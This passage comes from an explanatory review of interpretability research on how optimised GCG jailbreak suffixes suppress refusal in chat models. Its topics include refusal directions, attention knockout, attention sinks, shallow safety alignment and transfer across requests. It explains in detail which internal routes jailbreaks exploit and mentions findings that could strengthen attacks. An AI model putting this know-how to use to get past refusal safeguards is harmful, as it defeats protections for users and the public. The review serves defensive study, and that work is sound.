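Fully supporting the mechanism claim would also require showing that undoing the shift restores the refusal. The steering experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues comes closest, but it used different directions and models. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one suffix on one model.

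### Is there more than one refusal direction?

Subtracting averages picks up every typical difference between the two sets of requests, including differences that have nothing to do with refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradients to search for directions with two effects. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

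The resulting directions had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 14B normally scored 70.8. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered its score to 63.3, while removing the new one lowered it only to 67.9. A suffix that reduces activation along the difference-of-means direction may therefore be changing something besides refusal.

The removal requirement guards against accidental finds, which a gradient search in activation space could produce just as a gradient search over tokens can. A direction can pass only if the model's activations on ordinary harmful requests have a nonzero component along it. In the invented chatbot, *u* is already 0 on a harmful request, so removing it does nothing.

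Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions pass. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

The b's are perpendicular to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction inside it should control refusal. The researchers tested cones by sampling 256 directions and removing them one at a time. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone did worse as the cone gained dimensions, though less so in larger models.

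A cone could still describe a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions can affect each other through later layers. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (2, 3). If we set the first number to 0 before that layer, the result is (0, 1), so the second number falls from 3 to 1. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they removed a refusal direction that was perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction.

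They therefore introduced a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this standard, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the difference-of-means direction did. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal process.

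Suffixes can lower activation along at least one of these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues rewarded a GCG search for lowering activation along an independent direction as well as for producing a compliant opening, and it found suffixes that did both. These suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction directly. But because the search was explicitly rewarded for lowering activation along that direction, the result doesn't show whether ordinary suffixes do so. All the independent directions also came from searches with the same target answers, which the researchers say may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

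Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. The directions differ, and the safety-related ones are more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest this is because all the kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while each has a few of its own that affect the style of the refusal.

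If so, a suffix could disable the shared core or weaken only the features behind one kind of refusal. A drop along one averaged direction could result from either.

### Do different jailbreaks change the same thing?

If all jailbreaks acted on the same internal variable, a probe trained to predict success on some attacks should also predict it on others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The methods included many readable tricks, such as dictating the start of the answer or replacing letters with numbers. The researchers gave the attempts to five chatbots and trained probes to predict from the last token's activation whether each attempt would succeed.

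On new examples of familiar attacks, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three. The researchers then trained ten sets of probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful attack methods. Accuracy on the omitted method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without specific safety training, on which the probes did consistently better.

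Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. That may be right, but their probes could also have failed to transfer for a simpler reason. Success rates varied widely between methods. On one model, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by identifying which method an attempt used. This wouldn't help with an unfamiliar method, even if every successful attack changed the same variable. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

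They also used the probes to guide interventions. Interventions based on a small neural network had a larger effect on how often the models complied than those based on a linear probe, and they did not noticeably damage the models' general abilities. Some of what determines whether a jailbreak succeeds may therefore not lie along any single direction, and measuring only a refusal direction would miss it.

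Steering experiments suggest more similarity in how different kinds of jailbreak affect a model. *jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes vectors computed by subtracting a model's activations for a plain request from those for a jailbreak version of it. A vector from one group of jailbreaks also helped to prevent jailbreaks from other groups. The tests covered four chatbots, including two versions of Vicuna, and the jailbreaks included universal and request-specific GCG suffixes.

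The two results are compatible. A probe has to recognise what a particular attack changed inside the model, while a steering vector only has to move the model back towards refusing. If different internal changes can lead to the same decision, we would expect probes trained on some attacks to fail on others, and steering close to that decision to work against most of them. A low reading on a refusal direction may therefore show that a jailbreak suffix suppressed refusal without showing which internal changes caused this.

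### Where in the prompt does refusal appear?

Most of these measurements were taken at the end of the prompt. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for refusal at every position by copying activations from one prompt into another. They saved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's activations on "How to make a bomb?", then ran the model on "How to make a cake?" and replaced the activations at one position, over three consecutive layers, with the saved ones. If the model then refused to answer, the copied activations must have carried something that can cause refusal.

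Copying activations from "How to make a" had no effect because they are identical until the two prompts diverge. Copying them from "bomb" had an effect from the early layers onwards, but this mostly shows that the word is present. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the token just after the harmful word. It then weakened and partly recovered at the last position. This pattern held on average across 40 pairs of prompts, and the strongest effect moved to later positions in deeper layers.

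Hu and colleagues interpret this as the model forming a refusal soon after it reads the harmful word, with only a weaker version left at the end of the prompt for researchers who look only there. But copying an activation transfers all the information it contains. The activation at the question mark may carry the information that the request is about a bomb, and later layers may then use it to decide to refuse. In that case, the peak would show where the model represents the harmful topic in its most usable form, and the refusal would come later.

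A suffix can't erase the early signal, whatever it represents, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. Hu and colleagues built a detector to read this part of the prompt. It caught more than 85% of GCG attacks, even though they had not deliberately trained it on any. They set its threshold to falsely flag 10% of the harmless requests in a test designed to include many that look harmful.

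The early signal and the drop at the last token are consistent if representing a request as harmful and triggering a refusal are separate steps. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) review evidence for this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They cite *Representation Engineering* (2023), which found that models accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which interventions affected harmfulness and refusal separately. However, other studies in their review found that jailbreaks work by making the model represent requests as less harmful.

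Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers construct their directions. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Comparing refused requests with answered ones, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* does, has the same problem unless the sets include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. That study also reads activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B, so the same method may measure different stages of processing in different models.

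### Which changes explain a single jailbreak?

An average over many prompts can hide why a particular jailbreak worked, so Kumar and Ahuja look for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a successful jailbreak fail. They start with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. They then change the jailbreak's activations to match those of the original request, at one token and along one direction at a time. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, so most have human-readable descriptions.

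Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimate the effect of each change:

estimated effect = (slope of D along v at token i) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

Here v is a direction, and h_o and h_j are the activations for the original and jailbreak prompts at matching tokens. D is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the first word of its answer to each prompt. If the slope is −0.5 and the activations differ by 3 along v, the change should reduce the divergence by about 1.5. The method makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates because one change can make another redundant, and repeats.

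On a Llama chat model, the method restored refusal after an average of six changes. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20. The most important changes in the early layers were to the tokens of the request, while nearly all of those in later layers were to punctuation and template markers. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that the signal moves towards the end of the prompt in deeper layers.

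This method comes closer than ordinary steering to undoing what a jailbreak did, because it only restores values that the model computed for the refused version of the same request, while steering pushes an activation by an arbitrary amount. But a set of changes can restore refusal without being the set through which the jailbreak worked. If refusal has several independent causes, strengthening one might compensate for damage to another. The method also picks one change at a time, so it may miss a smaller set of changes that work only in combination.

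The average of six covers jailbreaks from a large general benchmark, so it isn't an estimate for optimised suffixes. Suffixes should be easier to explain in one respect, because adding one doesn't change the request or the activations at the request's tokens. There is nothing to restore at those tokens, so any explanation would have to involve the suffix's own tokens or the template markers after it. However, Kumar and Ahuja's token-matching procedure would need adjusting, because it stretches the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one and would pair some request tokens with the wrong counterparts.

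### Which concepts move when a suffix is added?

Most of the research above starts with refusal or harm and asks whether a jailbreak changes it. Scherbakov and colleagues took a broader approach, measuring how suffixes affected all 1,036 of their concept directions. They optimised a suffix for each of 520 harmful requests from one collection and 100 from another, and did so separately for three chatbots. They then averaged the activations at the last token, before the model had written any of its answer, and calculated

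shift = cos(average without suffix, v) − cos(average with suffix, v)

Here v is the direction for a pair of opposed concepts. A positive shift means the suffixes moved the average towards the second concept in the pair. For each direction, the researchers kept the layer with the largest shift, positive or negative, and then ranked the directions.

In Qwen3-8B, the ten largest activation shifts were all from refusing or resisting something towards going along with it. For example, the suffixes moved activations from resisting hypothetical framings towards accepting them, and from refusing to help with biological weapons towards helping. The shifts were present before the model answered, so they couldn't be a reaction to harmful text it had written.

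The table shows the results for the 520 requests, with harmfulness scored from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the scores after the researchers pushed the last token's activation against the shift along five of the most affected directions, or along random directions instead.

| Model | Success rate without and with suffix | Ten largest shifts | Harmfulness with suffix | After pushing back | After random push |
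|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5%, 56.9% | 0.165 to 0.202 | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5%, 38.1% | 0.131 to 0.152 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6%, 9.8% | 0.139 to 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The largest shifts in Gemma were about the same size as those in Llama, but the attacks on Gemma succeeded only about a quarter as often. Shifts of this size are evidently not enough to overturn a refusal. Because the averages include failed attacks, they don't show what distinguished the successful ones. Comparing successful and failed attacks within each model would be more informative.

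Pushing back had a clear effect in Qwen and a smaller one in Llama. Gemma had little harmful output left to prevent. With the push, Qwen refused at most 0.6% of harmless prompts on safety grounds, and the other models refused none. A push that simply forced the models to refuse would have made them refuse harmless requests too. The result therefore suggests that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones despite the suffix, and that the push helped them refuse the harmful ones.

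The names of the concepts are weaker evidence. With 1,036 directions and 36 layers, there are about 37,000 shifts to choose from in Qwen alone, and some would be large whatever text the researchers added. Scherbakov and colleagues compared their steering with random directions, but they don't describe comparing the shifts with those from random suffixes, so we can't tell which shifts are specific to jailbreaks. For example, one highly ranked pair contrasts applying a policy to plain text with complying with encoded requests. Any meaningless suffix might move activations towards the second concept just because it looks like encoded text.

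Showing only the largest shifts also makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. Each model's panel in the main chart contains four directions, most related to safety. The longer lists for Llama include shifts from inclusive to exclusive design, from guilt to innocence, and from verbosity to terseness. A suffix might cause these shifts too, but nobody would have predicted them from knowing that it stops refusals.

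The directions also overlap heavily. In Qwen, the direction for warmth and coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy and indifference. By one measure, the whole collection has only about ten effective dimensions. If a suffix moved an activation along a single direction, the projection onto any direction with a similarity of 0.9 to it would change by 90% as much. Ten related concepts at the top of a list may therefore reflect a single change. For this reason, Scherbakov and colleagues recommend using such readings to generate hypotheses.

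### Are suffixes "bugs that induce features"?

*Between the Bars* (2024) describes jailbreak suffixes as "bugs" that induce more general "features" in a model, meaning that the suffixes are very unlike the text the model normally reads but change the model in an understandable way.

Its evidence for the first half comes from comparing the suffixes with similar text. For each optimised suffix, the study made a baseline by replacing every token with its nearest neighbour, the token with the most similar vector. The model gave much lower probability to its most likely next token on the optimised suffixes than on the baselines. This is a sensible control, because the two suffixes should have similar content if tokens with similar vectors have similar meanings. But low confidence about the next token measures how unpredictable a text is, and a text such as a list of surnames can be unpredictable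 and still resemble the training data.

A standard clustering algorithm, run without labels, sorted the model's activations into two groups that largely matched the optimised and baseline suffixes. The study then subtracted the average activation at the end of the baseline suffixes from the average at the end of the optimised ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on plain harmful requests made the model answer them, and subtracting it made jailbreaking harder. This steering worked best in the middle layers.

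Of the four claims set out earlier, the sensitivity claim is true of any working suffix. "Induces features" is a mechanism claim, and the steering result supports part of it because the vector works on requests with no suffix. But the odd token in the invented chatbot would have produced the same clustering and steering results, even though *u* plays no part in ordinary refusals. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by finding their direction in ordinary requests before looking at a suffix, while *Between the Bars* found its vector in the suffixes themselves.

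The study's finding that attacks resemble the outputs they produce offers some support for the meaning claim. However, GCG's target usually restates the request, which could lead the search to choose tokens related to the topic whether or not they add information that isn't already in the request.

*Between the Bars* uses "bug" to mean an off-distribution input. The word had a different meaning in the earlier debate about images, where Nakkiran's bugs failed to transfer to newly trained models. An off-distribution input could still exploit something that every model trained on similar data would learn, so calling a jailbreak string a bug in this newer sense doesn't contradict the learned-structure claim. Finding out whether the strings exploit such shared structure would require testing them on retrained models, because measuring how unusual they look can't settle it.

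The mechanism claim would be easier to check. Researchers could compare the study's steering vector with a refusal direction computed from ordinary requests. If the two were nearly opposite, the strange text would be suppressing the same variable that controls ordinary refusals. If they were close to perpendicular, the vector might still affect refusal through later layers, or it might be another *u*. Measuring how much activations vary along the vector on ordinary prompts would help distinguish these two possibilities.

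## How does a suffix's influence reach the model's answer?

A jailbreak suffix can't change the activations within the request, so it can influence the model's answer only through the template markers that follow it or directly, as the model writes each token.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced these routes in Gemma2-2B, a small chatbot from 2024. They tested 1,200 GCG suffixes on 741 harmful requests and checked their findings on two other models.

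### Cutting the link and restoring it

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies a vector from each of these tokens by its weight and adds up the results. Attention knockout sets chosen weights to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a head at the last template marker gives the request a weight of 0.2, the suffix 0.5 and the template 0.3. Knocking out the suffix raises the request's weight to 0.4 and the template's to 0.6.

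When Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the link from the suffix to the template markers, nearly all the attacks failed. Part of this result follows from how the model works, because it computes the first word of its answer at the last marker. If the link is cut in every layer, the suffix can't affect that word, so a model that would have started with "I cannot" still will. The more informative part is that the suffix's direct link to the answer's tokens was rarely enough for the attack to succeed.

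Knockout also changes two things at once. In the example, it removes the suffix's contribution and doubles the weight on the request, and either change might bring back the refusal.

Patching, the method that Hu, Wang and colleagues used to copy activations from the bomb prompt to the cake prompt, also tests this route. When the researchers copied activations from successful attacks onto the template markers of failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. So the activations at these few tokens are usually enough to determine whether the model refuses. As with the bomb and cake prompts, though, patching can't show which part of an activation matters.

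### How much does the suffix contribute?

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the strength of the link with a dominance score. An attention layer's update to a template marker is a sum of contributions, one for each head and each token the head attends to. The score compares the suffix's contributions with the whole update:

D(suffix) = Σ_{j in suffix} Σ_h y_{j,h} · Y

y_{j,h} is the contribution from token *j* through head *h*, and Y is the sum of these contributions over all tokens and heads. Each y_{j,h} is a transformed vector from token *j* multiplied by the token's attention weight in that head, so a token with a modest weight can still contribute a lot if its transformed vector is long.

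Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) in total, the request (−1, 1) and the template (1, 0). The whole update is their sum, (4, 2). The dot products with this update are 18 for the suffix, −2 for the request and 4 for the template, which add up to 20. The suffix accounts for 90% of the total, and the request's share is slightly negative.

Successful suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as those in six comparison groups. Some excess is unsurprising, because a suffix can change the first word of the answer only by changing the template markers. More surprisingly, dominance at layer 20 had a correlation of 0.55 with universality, the share of different requests on which one suffix works. GCG's loss has no term for dominance, so the search wasn't directly rewarded for it. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some other property could make a suffix both dominant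 and universal.

The score measures how much of the update comes from the suffix, but not what the update does. If we rotate all three contributions in the example by 90 degrees, the update becomes (−2, 4) and every dot product stays the same. A later layer that uses only the first number would receive −2 instead of 4. Two suffixes could therefore have the same dominance score while one suppresses refusal and the other changes the language of the answer.

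### Weakening the strongest links

A defensive test provides better evidence that large contributions help cause the jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the links from the user's text to the template markers by attention weight, then shrank the contributions passing through the top 1%. Attack success fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, while the model's general ability declined slightly. The finding could also help attackers make stronger suffixes.

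This intervention is more selective than knockout because it leaves 99% of the links unchanged. It can also be applied without knowing where the request ends and the suffix begins. The small loss of ability suggests that ordinary prompts depend much less on these very strong links. However, an attacker who searched for suffixes while the defence was running might find ones that spread their influence over more links.

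*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* similarly reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. Sinks are often punctuation marks or template markers. Weakening the suffix tokens' influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The paper also addresses the direction of that influence, which Ben-Tov and colleagues left open. The sinks' effects lined up with the refusal direction and gradually reduced the activation along it from layer to layer. If these results hold, suffixes make large contributions that work against refusal.

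Neither result explains how the MLP layers, the small networks between attention layers, use what the suffix contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues left those layers for later work.

### Why do the first few words matter so much?

The template markers directly determine only the first word of the answer. Changing that word would achieve little if the model could still refuse after starting with "Sure". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that chatbots of the time could rarely refuse after such a start, because safety training had mostly changed the first few words of their answers, which they called shallow safety alignment.

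Part of their evidence comes from base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the same words reduced it from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model already learns from web text that people who begin by refusing usually don't go on to help, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

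Qi and colleagues gave trained chatbots and their base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. This suggests that the trained chatbots had learned to avoid starting a harmful answer, but not to stop one already begun.

The probability of a harmful answer has two factors:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

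Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.6. Their product is then 0.0006, so the model looks safe. If a suffix raises the first factor to 0.9, the product becomes 0.54, even if the suffix has no effect on the rest of the answer. GCG's loss measures only the first factor.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to lower the second factor. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut the answers off at varying points, and trained the model to switch to a refusal there. They included ordinary dialogues to preserve its other abilities. They then compared the original model with the new one, both under GCG and when they wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model:

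| Attack | Success on the original model | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The deeper training almost eliminated the attacks that supplied an opening but stopped only about half to two-thirds of the successful GCG attacks. If suffixes only produced the opening, we would expect GCG to fail about as often as the other attacks. The remaining successes suggest that some suffixes also affect later words. They could do this through the template markers, which the answer's tokens can still attend to, or through their direct link to the answer. Repeating the knockout test on the new model could distinguish these possibilities.

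### Does the suffix drown out the request?

A dominant suffix might work by distracting the model from the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured this in four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Attention Slipping*. They took the attention that the last prompt token gives to the harmful request with a suffix present and divided it by the attention it gives without one. In the earlier example, the request gets a weight of 0.2 with the suffix and 0.4 without it, so the ratio is 0.5.

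In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes some attention away from the request, which probably explains why the ratio began below 1. The further drop must have come from the choice of tokens, because the suffix's length didn't change. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Hu, Chen and Ho found a similar pattern in two kinds of readable jailbreak, one that wraps the request in a persuasive scenario and one that puts many example dialogues before it. They replaced much of the jailbreak text with a placeholder, then restored it in stages. As they restored more, attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. But each stage brought back everything about the restored text, including its meaning, so the drop in attention could be a side effect rather than the reason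 the attacks succeeded.

Their defence sharpens attention by making large weights larger and small ones smaller. It reduced the success of several attacks, but this doesn't settle the question either, because sharpening can also take attention away from the request. If the three weights in the example belonged to single tokens, squaring and rescaling them would lower the request's weight from 0.2 to about 0.11 and raise the suffix's from 0.5 to about 0.66. Hu, Chen and Ho acknowledge that the defence could work by making the model lose track of the request and so fail to give a useful harmful answer.

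In a successful jailbreak, the answer is about the request, so the suffix can't have drowned out the request completely. The suffix and the request may influence the answer by different routes. The suffix could dominate the template markers, which determine how the answer opens, while the answer's tokens get their topic by attending to the request. This would fit the knockout results, but testing it would require blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the request during a successful attack.

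The suppression may also be selective. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much each attention head's output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. It compared these contributions across harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of those same harmful requests. The jailbreaks included GCG suffixes and several readable methods.

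About 20 heads in each model contributed less to refusal during attacks, and most of these were in the first four layers. To imitate an attack, Yin and colleagues pushed the outputs of these heads away from refusal on ordinary harmful requests. Changing eight of them raised the share of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to 4.0% and 10.2%. Changing a few particular heads is therefore enough to cause a jailbreak, although they don't claim that every real attack works this way.

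Another 17 to 19 heads in each model contributed more to refusal during attacks. Yin and colleagues argue that these heads preserve the model's recognition of harm. But when they divided the contributions by token, the increase came from the attack text, not the request, so these heads may be responding to something suspicious in the jailbreak itself. The attack text also lowered one group's contributions and raised the other's, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had sorted the heads by how they changed when that text was present. Better evidence that the model still recognises harm comes from the 80 heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2 that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and responded similarly with and without the attack.

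"Overwhelming the context" is too simple a description if some heads lose their refusal signal while many others keep theirs. A suffix can dominate the total update at a marker without suppressing every head that detects harm.

It is harder to tell what the suffix puts in place of the missing signal. Besides the shifts towards compliance, Scherbakov and colleagues found shifts at the last template marker towards gaming a reward model and disclosing secrets. Each of these could be a separate part of what the suffix conveys to the model, or they could be side effects of one large shift, since the directions overlap heavily.

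### A weakness of attention or of training?

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* calls the problem a structural vulnerability of attention. There is a good case for this, because attention weights must add up to 1, so text that receives more attention leaves less for everything else. The arithmetic doesn't reserve a share for the request or limit how much one token can contribute. An attacker can therefore look for tokens that dominate the sum in almost any model that uses ordinary attention.

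Attention makes such dominance possible, but whether it leads to a harmful answer depends on where the model has learned to decide about refusing. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) found that many chatbots rely heavily on the template markers for this decision, and that reducing this reliance is a promising defence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that masking a few heads was enough to bypass refusal. On this view, suffixes exploit the fact that training has concentrated safety in a few places.

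Models may learn to use the markers this way because the markers appear just before every answer in chat training, which makes them a convenient place to gather information about what kind of answer to give. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting the markers that open the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the answer's own last token. The markers seem to make the model reassess the conversation, even in the middle of an answer.

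Qi and colleagues' experiment also favours the training explanation. Their extra training made GCG succeed less often without changing the architecture, and a purely architectural weakness should have survived that. The attacks that still worked may exploit the attention mechanism, or the extra training may have been too limited to remove the learned weakness.

The two explanations make different predictions about tasks unrelated to safety. If strong suffixes exploit a general weakness of attention, a search should find strings that dominate the template markers and override any instruction, such as a request to answer in French. If they exploit something specific to safety training, refusal should be easier to override than other behaviours that the same model learned equally well. Either result would help settle the learned-structure claim. Knowing the route isn't enough to settle it, because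 a suffix could use the same route in every model while exploiting different accidental quirks in each.

### Does the same thing happen in larger and newer models?

The studies of attention agree fairly well, but mostly on small open models from 2023 and 2024. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, according to *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue of published attacks. Yin and colleagues made a preliminary check on Llama-3-70B, but had too few successful attacks to treat it as more than supplementary. Even on the smaller models, only 2% to 3% of their roughly 10,000 attack prompts met their requirement that the model refuse the plain request and answer the jailbreak, so their findings describe an unusual minority of attacks.

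We have more evidence about how newer models behave than about the mechanisms involved. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and also tested eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that gradient-based search was still among the most effective ways to elicit harmful answers, and that letting users write the start of a model's answer was still risky. We would expect both results if alignment remained shallow, but they don't show that suffixes still work by dominating the template markers.

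The three safest open models in that comparison were all reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. This could affect how a suffix's influence reaches the answer, as well as how often the suffix succeeds. In a reasoning model, the template markers determine the first word of the reasoning, and the model may write hundreds of tokens before it commits to an answer. Each of those tokens can attend to the request, so a suffix that controls only the first few words has less control over the outcome.

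*ShallowDefend* (2026) creates a similar delay by training a model to write an assessment and a decision before its response. The differences between this model and a version without safety training were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. A successful suffix would have to influence the decision, perhaps by distorting the assessment or by acting on the decision token directly. Knocking out the suffix's links to the assessment and to the decision token, one at a time, would show which route it takes.

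## What does it show if one string works on many requests or many models?

A suffix that makes one model answer one request may work by coincidence. Coincidence seems less likely if the suffix also works on hundreds of other requests, or on models from several companies. Many researchers therefore treat this broader success as a sign that the suffix exploits something models have learned.

GCG's loss covers only the requests and models that researchers give it, so a string's success on other requests or models needs an explanation. An accident of one model's weights can't explain success on a second model, because separate training would produce different ones. On this argument, the two models must have something in common, probably learned from similar data.

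Each step of this argument has a gap. Researchers often run one search over several requests and models at once, as Zou and colleagues did, and some generality is then a result of optimizing for it. Success on many requests to one model doesn't rule out an accident, because all the requests pass through the same weights and a single accident can affect every one of them, as the odd token did in the invented chatbot. Two models can also share a weakness without having learned it separately from data, for example if one is a fine-tuned copy of the other or if they share an architecture and a method of safety training.

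The main objection to the argument is therefore that models trained alike can share the same flaw. Models do share many ordinary errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong on one benchmark. More accurate models agreed more often on errors, as did models with shared characteristics. Some shared errors may come from the same misleading data, so models can learn a shared flaw, but we can't tell whether they learned it just from the fact that one string works on many models.

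### Success on many requests

Suffixes often work on requests other than the one they were optimised for. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) added GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request to Mistral-7B, to unrelated harmful requests, and the suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time. The success rate varied little with the topic of either request, or with how far the search had lowered its loss. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that this transfer requires a shared structure for the suffixes to exploit.

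That structure may be only the template markers, which every request shares. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, the more universal suffixes tended to dominate these markers. A suffix that dominates them could work on many requests, regardless of which weakness it exploits there. Success across requests therefore suggests a common mechanism inside one model, but not that the model learned the weakness from data.

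Ball and colleagues looked for this mechanism in four chatbots: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each model, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 combinations. Many suffixes worked on some of the requests, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others.

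They measured three quantities at the end of each request:

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) that is perpendicular to r

Here r is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone, and a′ is the activation with the suffix added. If r is (1, 0), a is (4, 1) and a′ is (1, 5), the connectivity is 4, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

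Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each quantity relates to the odds that a suffix works. They accounted for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger overall. Each coefficient below is the change in the log odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. All are statistically significant except the connectivity coefficient for Llama 3.2.

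| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by these quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

For Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 21. With everything else at its average, the chance of success rises from about 3% to 39%. For Llama 2, the odds rise 37-fold, but the chance starts so low that it rises only from 0.06% to 2%.

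This is much broader support for the mechanism claim than Arditi and colleagues' measurements of one suffix on one model. In each model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

However, the regression doesn't show that the push causes the success. To measure the push, the researchers had to run the model on the same request and suffix whose outcome they were trying to predict. The opposite signs of connectivity and push also have a simple explanation. Connectivity minus push equals a′ · r, the reading with the suffix present. If only this reading mattered, higher connectivity would lower the odds of success and a larger push would raise them, as in the table.

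The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it was positively associated with success in all four models, with coefficients from 0.08 to 2.54. In the joint regression, its coefficient fell in every model and became negative in two. Suffixes that change activations a lot probably change them in most directions. Some of those directions could still matter, such as the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, but a single total for all orthogonal changes would hide their effects.

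Similarity between requests mattered much less. Ball and colleagues compared the request each suffix was originally found on with the request they tried it on, using the chatbot's activations and a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by 1.06 to 1.9 on the first measure and by 1.04 to 1.25 on the second. Neither measure explained more than 5% of the variance in any model. If suffixes worked mainly by adding information about a topic, they should have worked clearly better on related requests. But all the requests were harmful questions, and a more varied set might have shown a stronger effect.

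### Suffixes that impose a format

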